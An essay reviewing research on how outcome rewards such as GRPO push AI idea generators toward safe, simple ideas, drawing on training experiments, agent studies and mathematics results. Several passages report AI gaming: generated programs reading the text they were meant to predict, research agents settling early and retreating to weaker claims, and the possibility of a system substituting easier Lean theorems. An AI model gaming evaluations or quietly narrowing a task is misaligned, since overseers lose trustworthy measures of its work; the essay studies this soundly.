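The model changes after every batch, so a run of batches without a bold success makes bold ideas less common and the next success less likely. If the share of bold ideas falls from 10% to 1%, about 94% of batches contain no bold success. Ramasubramanian and colleagues found that methods that maximise average reward failed to learn a maze task when they started from models that solved it only 0.01% of the time.

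Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often a batch changes the model without containing a particular rare kind of success. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO learns nothing from a batch in which every output gets the same reward, so they excluded such batches. If N is the batch size, μ the chance that an output succeeds and τ the chance that it is a success of the rare kind, the probability is

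(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ.

In this example, μ is 0.725 and τ is 0.005, so the formula gives 40% for batches of two, 89% for batches of eight and 53% for batches of 128. Medium-sized batches do the most damage because very small ones often teach the model nothing and very large ones usually include the rare success.

When a batch contains only common successes, training makes those more probable. Probabilities add up to 1, so other outputs become less probable, including good ones that did not appear in the batch. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a generator with 128,000 possible outputs, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of a correct output rose at every batch size, but at medium sizes it became concentrated on fewer correct outputs.

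They also tried giving less weight to batches with many successes. For a 7-billion-parameter language model trained in batches of eight, this raised the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%. The result shows that training can suppress rare successes, but it provides little evidence about bold research ideas, because mathematics problems have known answers and each correct solution earns the same reward.

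Simple learning rules can similarly come to favor safe options, even without a language model. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, studied ε-greedy, a rule that usually picks the option with the best average reward so far and occasionally picks one at random. Under a wide range of conditions, when two options had the same true average, the rule came to choose the less variable one almost always. For a time, it could favor the less variable option even when the riskier one had the higher average reward.

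Psychologists have a related explanation for human caution, called the "hot stove effect". Someone who tries the bold idea 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no success. If they then give up, they never see a success that could correct their low opinion of it. Someone who overrates the idea is more likely to find the mistake, because they keep trying it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that merely trying an option less often after bad results is enough to cause the effect.

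Haupt and Narayanan describe two corrections. One gives more weight to results from options the rule was unlikely to choose, and the other starts with optimistic estimates of rarely tried options. The second is close to an exploration bonus.

### How GRPO limits the reward for a breakthrough

GRPO adds a distortion of its own. It arises when GRPO scores an idea against its group, meaning all the ideas sampled for the same prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the formula:

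score = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

Training makes an idea more probable if its score is positive and less probable if its score is negative. Subtracting the group's mean reward is fairly harmless, but dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's rewards vary, limits how much a large success can count.

To see why, suppose one idea's reward is above the group mean by an amount d. In a group of G ideas, the differences from the mean add up to zero, so the other G − 1 ideas must be below it by d in total. The standard deviation is smallest when they share this amount equally, and even then it equals d ÷ √(G − 1). Dividing d by the standard deviation therefore gives at most

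√(G − 1).

The limit on an idea's score is about 11.3 in a group of 128 and about 2.6 in a group of eight. A lone success in a group of failures gets exactly this score whether its reward is 1, 20 or a million. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, only the sign of the difference between the two rewards matters, so the better idea gets +1 and the worse one gets −1.

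The following calculation is a worked illustration with invented numbers. It assumes that:

- each of the 128 ideas in a group has a 0.1 chance of being bold and a 0.9 chance of being safe;
- the ideas succeed or fail independently of each other;
- the reward equals the payoff, with no cap, delay or difference in cost;
- the model can make bold ideas as a whole more or less probable;
- the other parts of GRPO, such as the limit on how far one update can move the model, have no effect.

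The table compares a typical group with no bold success to a typical group with one.

| | No bold success | One bold success |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Group standard deviation | 0.45 | 1.75 |
| Score of a failed idea | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| Score of a safe success | +0.62 | +0.07 |
| Score of the bold success | – | +10.9 |

The single breakthrough makes its group's standard deviation almost four times as large as the other group's. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the breakthrough scores 10.9, when it would have scored about 43 with the other group's standard deviation. This division doesn't change how ideas rank within a group, but it does harm across groups because it gives failures heavy weight in groups without a breakthrough and reduces the weight of every result in groups with one.

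On average, bold ideas fail 19 times for every success. Averaged over all possible groups, the success scores about +9.2 and the 19 failures together score about −20.4. A bold idea therefore scores about −0.56 on average, compared with about +0.06 for a safe idea. GRPO makes bold ideas less probable even though their average reward is higher.

A larger payoff wouldn't solve the problem in this example. Even with an unlimited payoff, a bold idea would score about −0.38 on average, because a success can't score above the limit.

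Without the division, each score is simply the reward minus the group mean. A bold idea then averages +0.18 and a safe idea averages −0.02, so training moves in the right direction. The group size no longer affects the sign, although it matters a great deal when the division is in place:

| Ideas per group | Highest possible score | Groups with no bold success | Average bold score with division |
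|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 11.3 | 53% | −0.56 |
| 256 | 16.0 | 28% | −0.25 |
| 512 | 22.6 | 8% | −0.02 |
| 1,024 | 32.0 | 0.6% | +0.07 |

When groups are very large, nearly all of them contain a few bold successes, so the standard deviation varies little between groups and the distortion mostly disappears. The distortion is worst for a generator that already proposes few bold ideas. If half of the 128 ideas were bold, bold and safe ideas would have almost the same average score.

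### What happens when developers drop the division

Bereket and Leskovec found a related bias in a trained model, though no experiment has tested this exact illustration. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), they had a language model predict the probability that disrupting one gene would strongly affect a cell's activity, using results from real CRISPR experiments. The reward depended on how well the prediction matched an outcome that was partly random.

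With the division, the model became badly overconfident. The average difference between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies was 0.29, compared with 0.04 without the division. Bereket and Leskovec attribute the bias to differences in standard deviation between groups with different outcomes, much like the differences between groups with and without a breakthrough. They also prove that without the division, the expected score is (G − 1) ÷ G times the correct value. For 128 ideas, this shrinks all scores by less than 1% and doesn't change their signs.

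Their model predicted results but did not choose which hypotheses to test, so the experiment confirms the mechanism but not the drift toward safe ideas. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains a model to forecast events, leaves out the division for a similar reason. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved the quality and variety of answers when another model supplied noisy scores, but made little difference in mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards.

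Keeping the division also has benefits. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that it adjusts the size of each training step to suit the question. With right-or-wrong rewards, the division can also give rare successes more weight. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it makes the score of a single success about three times larger in a group of eight and up to ten times larger in groups of 64 to 128. In a controlled simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO improved on the hardest questions while the version without the division stalled.

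These findings are compatible with the illustration. When every success gets a reward of 1, a group with few successes has a small standard deviation, so dividing by it gives those successes more weight than successes on easier questions. When rewards differ greatly in size, a rare success produces a large standard deviation, so the division reduces its weight. A developer who rewards confirmation across many questions may reasonably keep the division, but one who rewards ideas by the size of their success, with a few hundred ideas or fewer per group, has a strong reason to drop it.

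Dropping the division by the standard deviation doesn't always stop a model from settling on safe ideas. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained models to rewrite programs so that they ran faster. Copying the original program unchanged is completely safe in this task, because the copy still works and is never slower. Models trained with GRPO ended up copying the input, and so did models trained with RLOO, which compares each output with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

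## An experiment that trained an idea generator on executed results

In January 2026, Si and colleagues reported a direct test of how outcome rewards affect an idea generator. The generator proposed changes to AI training programs, computers ran the changed programs, and the measured results served as the reward. The average idea improved, but the best idea in each round did not. On one task, the generator ended up proposing little except two simple changes.

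### From an idea to a score

The generator writes its idea in ordinary language, and an automated *executor* turns the idea into an experiment. A language model reads the idea and the existing program, then writes ten versions of the code change. If a version can't be merged into the program, the model is given the error and can revise that version up to twice. The executor takes the first version that merges, finds free GPUs and runs the experiment. The program can still crash after the merge, in which case the idea has failed.

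One task was to improve a method for post-training, which is the further training of a language model after it has learned from general text. The starting program used GRPO to teach mathematics to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The reward was the model's highest accuracy on held-out problems within a fixed time. The starting program reached 48.0%.

The other task, speeding up the pretraining of a model with 124 million parameters, came from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train this model to a set level of error as fast as possible. Si and colleagues instead fixed the training time and used 1 ÷ loss as the reward, where loss measures how badly the model predicts held-out text. The unmodified program had a loss of 3.255, or a reward of 0.307.

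Early in development, some generated programs gave the small model access to the words it was supposed to predict. The team therefore locked the evaluation settings and fed the model its test text one token at a time.

The generator was Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model that the team trained with standard GRPO. Every round used the same prompt, which contained the starting program and a request for improvements. In each round, the model generated 256 ideas for the post-training task, which took 256 GPUs to test all at once, or 128 ideas for the pretraining task, which took 1,024 GPUs. An idea that failed to run got a reward of 0.

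### The average rose and the best did not

| | Post-training | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of training | 40 | 68 |
| Reward of the unmodified program | 0.480 | 0.307 |
| Average reward at the start | 0.253 | 0.194 |
| Average reward at the end | 0.343 | 0.246 |
| Best reward in each round | no clear upward trend | no clear upward trend |

Even after training, the average idea did much worse than leaving the program alone.

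On the pretraining task, the generator converged on two ideas: replacing RMSNorm with LayerNorm (both standard ways of keeping the numbers inside a network in a steady range) and averaging the model's parameters over several points in its training. These two ideas accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of 128 by the end.

Parameter averaging is part of the best pretraining recipe in the study, but researchers learn very little from testing it dozens of times in every round. The generator was already quite repetitive before training, and the reward made it more repetitive.

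Qwen3-30B writes out its reasoning before it states an idea. During training, this reasoning quickly became shorter, while the ideas stayed about the same length. Si and colleagues compared the 30% of ideas with the longest reasoning to the 30% with the shortest over the first 20 rounds. The ideas with longer reasoning were consistently less likely to run successfully. They hypothesize that longer reasoning leads to more complicated ideas, which crash more often, so training favored short reasoning. This is plausible, but the comparison shows only a correlation.

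### Where the gain came from

The low starting averages suggest that many ideas scored zero. We can estimate how many by assuming that every idea that ran did exactly as well as the unmodified program. For the pretraining task,

share of ideas that ran = average reward ÷ 0.307,

which gives 63% at the start and 80% at the end. The same calculation for the post-training task gives 53% and 71%. These figures are inferences, but they fit a separate test in which GPT-5 implemented ideas from several models and between 42% and 78% of them ran.

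Better ideas alone can't explain the pretraining gain. If the share of ideas that ran had stayed at 63%, the ones that ran would have needed an average loss of about 2.57 by the end to produce that gain. The best recipe in the study, which came from a stronger model, only reached 3.14.

The estimate is less certain if the first ideas that ran were worse than the unmodified program. When Si and colleagues had GPT-5 propose new methods for the same task, the ones that ran had an average loss of 3.89. If Qwen3-30B's first ideas that ran were equally bad, about 76% of its ideas ran at the start, and most of the gain came from dropping ideas that made the program worse. Under either assumption, the generator mainly learned to avoid ideas that crashed or made the program worse, and hardly any of the gain came from beating the unmodified program.

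The post-training gain is harder to split between better ideas and fewer failures because accuracy varies more. If better ideas alone explained the gain, the average accuracy of the ideas that ran would have had to rise from 48% to about 65%. Ideas from much stronger models averaged between 44% and 48% on this task, so fewer failures probably account for much of this gain too.

### Why a better idea earned so little

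The pretraining reward penalized failure far more than it rewarded success. The study's best recipe reached the contest's target in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the unmodified program. Yet its loss of 3.14 gives a reward of 0.318, about 4% more than the 0.307 for a change that does nothing. A crash loses the full 0.307. If the alternative were a harmless change that always ran, even this recipe would have to run more than 96% of the time to earn a higher average reward.

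GRPO's scoring doesn't fix this. Suppose 63% of a group's ideas run and match the unmodified program, and the rest fail. A failed idea then scores −1.31 and a matching one scores +0.76. The study's best recipe would score about +0.84. That recipe nearly halves the training time, but training would push the generator toward it only slightly harder than toward a change with no effect. GRPO's cap on large successes has little effect here because the reward for a success is never large.

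A reward equal to the improvement over the unmodified program, with 0 for anything else, could have reduced the problem. A change that ran but improved nothing would then have earned no more than a crash, so training would have pushed the generator less toward such changes.

The reward scale can't be the whole explanation, though, because the best reward didn't rise on the post-training task either. On that task, an idea that reached 69.4% accuracy, the highest in the study, would need to run only about 69% of the time to match the average reward of a harmless change.

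### Easy to implement or likely to be true

In a summary for general readers, Si and colleagues describe the trained models as converging on "safe, simple ideas". The evidence for "simple" is stronger than the evidence for "safe", because a crashed run doesn't show that a hypothesis was false.

The team reports that most crashes involved complicated changes or software packages that the executor didn't support. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed adding a component that predicts future rewards. The idea was conventional, since many reinforcement learning methods already include such a component, but the program failed to run.

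Ideas whose code ran could also get misleading scores. Another Sonnet 4.5 proposal gave a model extra reward for answers unlike its other answers. Si and colleagues note that it resembles a method other researchers had recently published. The executor's version reached 19.2% accuracy, less than half that of the unmodified program. That version was a single quick attempt that measured similarity by overlapping words, so its low score is weak evidence against the general idea.

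The drift was therefore at least partly toward ideas that are easy to carry out. That would matter less in a laboratory with skilled engineers, where a complicated idea is more likely to get a fair test. Si and colleagues didn't collect outside estimates of how probable each hypothesis was, so we can't tell from the study whether the hypotheses also became more probable.

### Three attempted fixes

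Si and colleagues tried three changes to the training, all on the post-training task. They stopped each one early because it showed no clear gain.

- **Varied prompts.** From the second round on, the prompt included a random selection of ideas from the previous round with their results. Rewards did not improve noticeably in the early rounds.
- **A length reward.** The generator earned up to 0.3 extra for longer output. Its reasoning stopped shrinking, but the total reward did not rise. The maximum bonus was larger than the average accuracy reward at the start, so the generator could gain a lot just by writing more.
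- **A similarity penalty.** The generator lost reward for using the same words as ideas from the previous round. The similarity between rounds stayed steady and the average reward rose, but not markedly faster than in the main experiment.

The penalty may be weak because it counts words. A generator can describe parameter averaging in many ways without proposing a new idea. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, found that measures of varied wording changed by only 2% to 8% when they trained a generator with GRPO. Measures of how many kinds of method it proposed changed by 18% to 29%, all toward less variety.

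These fixes deserve a longer trial. The main experiment took 40 rounds to raise the average by 0.09 on this task, so a slow benefit might not show up in the first few rounds. The team also reports no trial of the fixes on the pretraining task, where it counted the two repeated ideas.

### Searching without training

Si and colleagues got much better results when they used the same executor for evolutionary search, which leaves the generator's parameters unchanged. A model proposes a batch of ideas, the executor tests them, and the results go into the prompt for the next batch. For half of the second batch, the researchers prompted the model for variants that combined the strengths of successful ideas, and for the other half, they prompted it for something completely different from earlier ideas. Later batches contained more variants and fewer new directions.

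Within ten rounds, the search found a post-training method that reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the unmodified program. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment reached 68.8%. On the pretraining task, the best recipe cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, although the human record in December 2025 was about 2.1 minutes.

With GPT-5 on the pretraining task, three rounds of search also found better ideas than repeated sampling did in 240 fresh attempts. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped improving, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas over more rounds.

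A crash during search wastes one experiment but, unlike a crash during training, doesn't make similar ideas less probable in the model itself. The search also keeps its best result, however poor the rest of the batch is.

In the pretraining task, where lower loss is better, Si and colleagues used a language model to sort the search's ideas into changes to existing settings, such as the learning rate, and new methods that required new code.

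| Source of the ideas | Settings, average loss | Settings, best loss | New methods, average loss | New methods, best loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.254 | 3.195 | 3.894 | 3.170 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.251 | 3.208 | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.329 | 3.147 | 3.419 | 3.141 |

For all three models, new methods did worse on average than changes of settings, but the best new method was at least as good as the best change of settings. Training for average reward would therefore push a generator toward changing settings, even though there is reason to keep trying new methods when the goal is to find the best result.

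New methods may have done better partly because more of them were tried. GPT-5 proposed more than five times as many new methods as changes of settings, so new methods had more chances to produce the best result. Sonnet 4.5 had the most even split, and its best new method and best change of settings tied. But on the post-training task, its best change of settings reached 69.4%, while its best new method reached 67.4%. The 69.4% was the study's best post-training result, so a preference for small changes isn't always a mistake.

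The comparison between search and training isn't fair. The search used three models that were much stronger than Qwen3-30B and showed them earlier results. But training used far more experiments, with roughly 10,200 ideas for the post-training task and 8,700 for the pretraining task, compared with 500 and 800 for each search. Running the search with Qwen3-30B would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

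### Fix the objective or fix the executor

In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) used this experiment in a test of how language models choose research directions. They gave eight models summaries of recent papers and, for each summary, asked them to choose between a next step the paper recommended and one taken from a similar paper.

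Given the same summary, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B chose different problems to work on. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the learning objective, arguing that training had failed to raise the best result even though more than 90% of ideas already ran. GPT-OSS 120B chose to improve the executor, on the grounds that a generator will keep to simple ideas if complicated ones can't run reliably. Trehan and Chopra don't treat either choice as correct, and Si and colleagues recommend work on both problems.

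Opus 4.5's argument relies on the rate above 90% from a different part of the study, in which Claude models implemented their own pretraining ideas. For Qwen3-30B, the rate estimated from the average reward was about 63% at the start, so a poor executor could well have shaped what the model learned.

But a better executor probably wouldn't be enough to keep a generator from narrowing. Zou and colleagues trained a generator on ideas from the same nanoGPT contest without running any programs during training. Instead, a verifier model trained on past results scored each idea by its likely usefulness. Ideas couldn't lose reward by crashing, but the generator still became narrower. The most common of five families of method grew from 42% to 62% of its ideas.

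Zou and colleagues' experiment also weakens the suspicion that Si and colleagues' generator collapsed only because it saw a single prompt. Zou and colleagues trained on 79 examples with different histories of earlier changes. Their generator had only 0.5 billion parameters, and they tested it on only 28 prompts. Both the average score and the best of eight scores rose on the ten prompts from the contest track used in training. On the 18 prompts from another track, the average fell slightly and the best barely changed. The verifier gave all these scores, so the higher best score doesn't show that any idea worked better in practice.

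Zou and colleagues tested whether a more accurate reward would keep ideas more varied. They added different amounts of random noise to the verifier's scores, so that it ranked pairs of ideas correctly 55%, 67% or 83% of the time. After training, the share of the most common family was 49.1%, 58.8% and 62.5% respectively, so the most accurate reward produced the narrowest generator. One likely reason is that noise slows all learning, including the learning that narrows the generator. Still, the result provides no evidence that accurate scores alone keep ideas varied.

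Changing the reward did help. Zou and colleagues reduced the scores of ideas from families that usually score well, except the best idea in each family. The most common family's share fell to 34%, lower than before the GRPO training. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) also attributes the problem to the objective. It warns that training for expected reward can make a model collapse to safe actions, and aims for the single best result instead.

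The narrowing was less severe when Zou and colleagues trained a generator to propose improvements to the compiler for the Rust programming language. There, GRPO raised the top family's share only from 23% to 26%. In a commercial recommendation system, where a coding agent carried out the ideas, the trained generator's top idea reduced the system's loss in 68% of cases, compared with 32% for human experts. The correction for common families raised this only to 69%, but it raised the chance that at least one of the top three ideas worked from 79% to 83%. Any reduction in loss counted as a success, so these figures could come from many small, safe improvements.

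An executor that repairs its own failures might reduce the penalty on complicated ideas. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 that could read the logs of a failed experiment, correct the settings and run it again. They argue that a search guided only by final scores may abandon a good direction after a failure that an agent could have fixed.

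Yet nine of these agents, working in parallel, also converged on a few directions when they weren't given different starting points. Giving each agent its own direction kept the ideas varied and led to a higher final score. The agents' parameters never changed during the work, so reward training can't have caused this convergence.

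## Other sources of narrow ideas, and the effect of fixing the question

A generator that proposes narrow ideas after outcome training may also have done so before. Si and colleagues' generator was already repetitive in the first round of the pretraining task, so looking only at its final ideas would have made the reward seem responsible for all of the repetition. Several studies from 2026 provide a baseline by measuring the ideas of models without outcome training.

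### How narrow ideas are without an outcome reward

For *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. Each idea was generated from five related papers by human researchers, using one of five language models and one of five methods. The simplest method was a single prompt, and the others were agents that could search for more papers and revise their proposals. Every method included an instruction to produce novel ideas. Nobody tested the ideas, so no agent could learn from their success or failure.

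To compare ideas, Tang and Yang used a model that converts each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They calculated the cosine distance between these lists, which is 0 when two lists point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. The *spread* in the table is the average distance between ideas in the same research area. The other column gives an idea's distance from the centre of its five starting papers.

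| Source | Spread | Distance from starting papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 0.599 | 0.410 |
| All AI ideas | 0.554 | 0.322 |
| Single prompt | 0.546 | 0.265 |
| AI Scientist | 0.548 | 0.320 |
| ResearchAgent | 0.570 | 0.313 |
| Co-Scientist | 0.563 | 0.328 |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.541 | 0.382 |

The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers and stayed about a fifth closer to the starting literature. They were less spread out in 11 of 12 fields, all but mathematics, and closer to the starting literature in all 12. The gap in spread was largest for GPT-5.4, the only proprietary model in the study, so the effect wasn't limited to small models.

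Agent Laboratory prompted its model for ideas that were "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Its ideas were the furthest from the starting papers but also the most alike. Telling a model to be unusual may therefore make it unusual in the same way each time.

Some of the gap probably comes from how the comparison was made. An idea that combines five papers tends to lie between them, which pulls AI ideas toward the middle of an area. The human papers in the distance comparison were later papers that cited at least one of the five. A paper can cite another in passing, so some of these were probably not attempts to build on the starting papers.

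Tang and Yang also found that the AI ideas covered 28.5% of the following year's most common keywords in their field, compared with 36.5% for the later human papers. This is weak evidence of timidity, since a bold idea could miss popular topics too. The measures of spread and distance compare whole ideas, each with a question and a method, so they can't show whether the agents kept to old questions or old methods.

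### Ideas based on scientists' own papers

The survey in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* gave models much less freedom. The researchers had a model extract the puzzle addressed by each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, leaving out the authors' own hypotheses. 26 language models then proposed hypotheses for these puzzles, and the researchers invited the preprints' authors to rate five hypotheses each. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

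Ordinary chat models tended to propose similar hypotheses. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, proposed hypotheses about as varied as the human authors' were. Developers usually train reasoning models with outcome rewards on mathematics and programming problems, so such training evidently doesn't have to make hypotheses more alike. The survey attributes the variety to the reasoning itself. This explanation might also be relevant to Si and colleagues' generator, whose reasoning became shorter as its ideas narrowed, though nobody has tested the connection.

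Reasoning models matched human variety in the survey, but every model in Tang and Yang's study fell short of it. This may be because the survey gave models a specific puzzle, while Tang and Yang's agents had to find their own question. The two studies also used different models and measures, so the contrast is only weak evidence for this explanation.

Substantive null hypotheses, which predict that an effect people might expect is absent, were very rare. Human authors proposed them in only 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them much less often. For 90.6% of the papers whose authors had proposed one, no model did.

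Scientists seldom publish failed investigations, so the text that models learn from contains few null findings. Training on human preferences could also make models reluctant to predict that an effect is absent, but base models, which haven't had that training, did not consistently propose more null hypotheses. Models therefore seem to propose few null hypotheses at least partly because of the text they learn from, and seeing this pattern after outcome training doesn't show that the reward caused it.

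Null hypotheses can be safe or bold. In 1982, "famotidine does not change eye colour" would have been very safe, while "stress does not cause ulcers" would have contradicted what most physicians believed. A confirmation reward would favour the eye colour hypothesis. Many such nulls from a trained generator would be an unusually clear sign of drift, because models propose so few to begin with.

### What scientists want to pursue

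The scientists in the survey also said how willing they would be to pursue each hypothesis. In a statistical model of their answers, the probability that a hypothesis was true had a coefficient of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. The researchers who ran the survey conclude that scientists are risk-averse. The preference for probable ideas was strongest in biology and medicine, where failed experiments are expensive.

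Risk aversion isn't the only explanation, because a scientist who cared only about average payoff would also prefer the more probable of two equally valuable hypotheses. The ratings did not include how much a hypothesis would matter if it were true, and novelty is a poor substitute for that.

Scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as more probable but less novel. This preference could narrow an idea generator before any reward is calculated. If scientists choose which of its ideas to test, they will mostly test familiar and probable ones, and untested ideas can't earn an outcome reward. Even a large reward for bold successes would then rarely be given.

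The social science results count against the view that models propose only the obvious. Scientists rated the AI hypotheses in social science as less probable than those in any other field, and also as less novel and less feasible. Obvious hypotheses should be rated as probable, but an idea can evidently be both unoriginal and unlikely. The differences between fields were small on a nine-point scale, and the survey tentatively suggests that models do worse where scholars hold many competing theories.

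Language models are poor substitutes for these human raters. The models' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale and never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 for novelty and the authors' own hypotheses 4.36, a difference the scientists' ratings did not support. A developer who used a model like this to monitor a generator's originality could easily miss a decline.

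### Agents that settled too early

An agent can also narrow its work after it has chosen a good idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and more for computing. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results.

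Both agents understood the questions and began with hypotheses much like the human authors' first ideas. Each tested its most ambitious hypothesis first, using small or artificial datasets, and dropped it within ten hours when the result was weak.

The agent on the personas question had planned to explore for 42 hours and try three methods. It settled on the first method after five hours, when a quick test gave some positive results, and never seriously considered the others. The agent on the data question rejected one hypothesis after another and committed to a paper about a negative result 40 hours ahead of schedule. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

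Their own automated reviewers kept rejecting the drafts. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less, without changing the approach. The human authors gave the final papers 2 and 1 out of 6. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals inside the model and then concluded that no useful ones existed.

These agents didn't learn from a reward during the project, since their parameters stayed fixed. Still, the pattern resembles the hot stove effect, because the agents would drop an ambitious idea after one poor trial. Their negative results are also unlike the null hypotheses missing from the survey. The agents hadn't predicted that an effect would be absent, but concluded that it was after tests too weak to show this.

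Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same problems, so the first setup probably did not cause them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

### Why drift needs a choice of target

A generator can drift toward easier hypotheses only if it has some freedom to choose what it will try to show. Suppose someone in 1982 had asked for any hypothesis about ulcers that a trial would support. The famotidine comparison would have been an excellent answer, but it would not have answered a request for a treatment that keeps most patients free of ulcers for years.

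But setting the question isn't always enough. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had a set question but could decide how much of an answer to offer, and they offered less and less. Si and colleagues set both the task and an automatic score, but their generator could still earn a good reward without improving the program. To prevent this, the reward has to depend on a full answer to the question.

Mathematics comes close to this. People state a theorem, and an argument either proves it or does not. If they write the theorem and proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can check every step, and it won't accept a proof of an easier theorem in place of the one stated.

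Someone still has to translate the theorem into Lean correctly. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, points out that a mistranslation could cause Lean to check a different theorem from the intended one. A system that wrote its own Lean statements could therefore replace a hard question with an easier one, on purpose or by accident. This is unlikely when the statement is short and uses standard definitions.

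A proof checker also doesn't prevent trivial results when the system chooses the theorem, since a system rewarded for each new proof could keep proving statements such as 1,000,001 + 1 = 1,000,002 forever.

### Hard problems that people chose

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results from an unreleased model on open mathematics problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and released 722 papers on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 (about 234, or roughly 6% of all the problems posed) and proved special cases of another 27%.

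The model here could not choose its own problems. A generator that could, and that earned a point for each success, would have had good reason to avoid a list like this, since more than nine in ten of the problems led to no published result. The solved problems weren't just the easiest ones. Leech and colleagues count 90 of them in an AI-compiled ranking of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

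Even in mathematics, a model can end up answering an easier question than the one it was given. For about 100 problems, the model proved only a special case of what people had asked. These results may be valuable, but if a developer rewarded them as much as full solutions, a model could learn to look for the easiest special case. Giving them no reward would ignore real progress on problems that are too hard to solve at once.

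One of the full solutions was a proof, checked in Lean, of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find solutions even slightly better than those of a standard method, meaning that no fast algorithm is thought to exist. The proof depends on a code, a way of writing information with enough redundancy to reveal errors. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called it "some crazy recursive construction" (text messages quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). She still suspects that there may be a proof using a more natural, already known code.

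Other solutions found new uses for existing methods. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer nonetheless called the solutions "deeply creative". The release also includes a major advance on the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. Leech and colleagues note that the paper on this advance presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

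These results are strong evidence that a language model can find methods well beyond the familiar ones when a question requires it. The narrowness that Tang and Yang measured is therefore not unavoidable in language models, though the models they tested were different and mostly much smaller. Even when the question is fixed, outcome training can still concentrate a model on a few kinds of correct solution. But if the familiar methods all fail, the model has to try something else to get any reward.

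The results don't show how outcome rewards affect how bold a model's ideas are, because OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* doesn't describe how the company trained the model. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complains that without such details, nobody can tell how well the system would work outside mathematics. OpenAI may have rewarded the model for correct proofs, or its ability may come mostly from something else.

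The results also don't show that the model can choose good questions. Mathematicians had already decided that these problems were important, often over decades of failed attempts. A system that proposes its own hypotheses has to judge their importance, and success on set problems doesn't test that ability. The pressure toward safe questions could also shift to the people who write the list. A company that wanted a high success rate could pose easier problems.

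Experimental science could adopt part of this arrangement, with people setting hard questions and the system choosing how to answer them. Failure would usually cost much more than in mathematics. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate $100 to $1,000 of computing per result, so even 4,000 attempts at the higher price would cost about $4 million. Few laboratories could afford thousands of clinical or biological studies if nine in ten failed.

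The system would also depend on people to ask the right questions. In 1982 few gastroenterologists would have asked which bacterium causes ulcers, because they thought they already knew the cause. But they might well have asked why ulcers kept coming back after treatment, and the infection hypothesis would have been an answer.

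## What paying by results does to human scientists

Funders have rewarded human scientists for results for decades, so there are records of how such rewards affect whole careers. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes how the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects in 1980. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work but thought the third, on changing chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance. NIH gave Capecchi the grant but advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and within four years he had a working method, for which he later won a Nobel Prize. NIH renewed the grant with the comment "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice."

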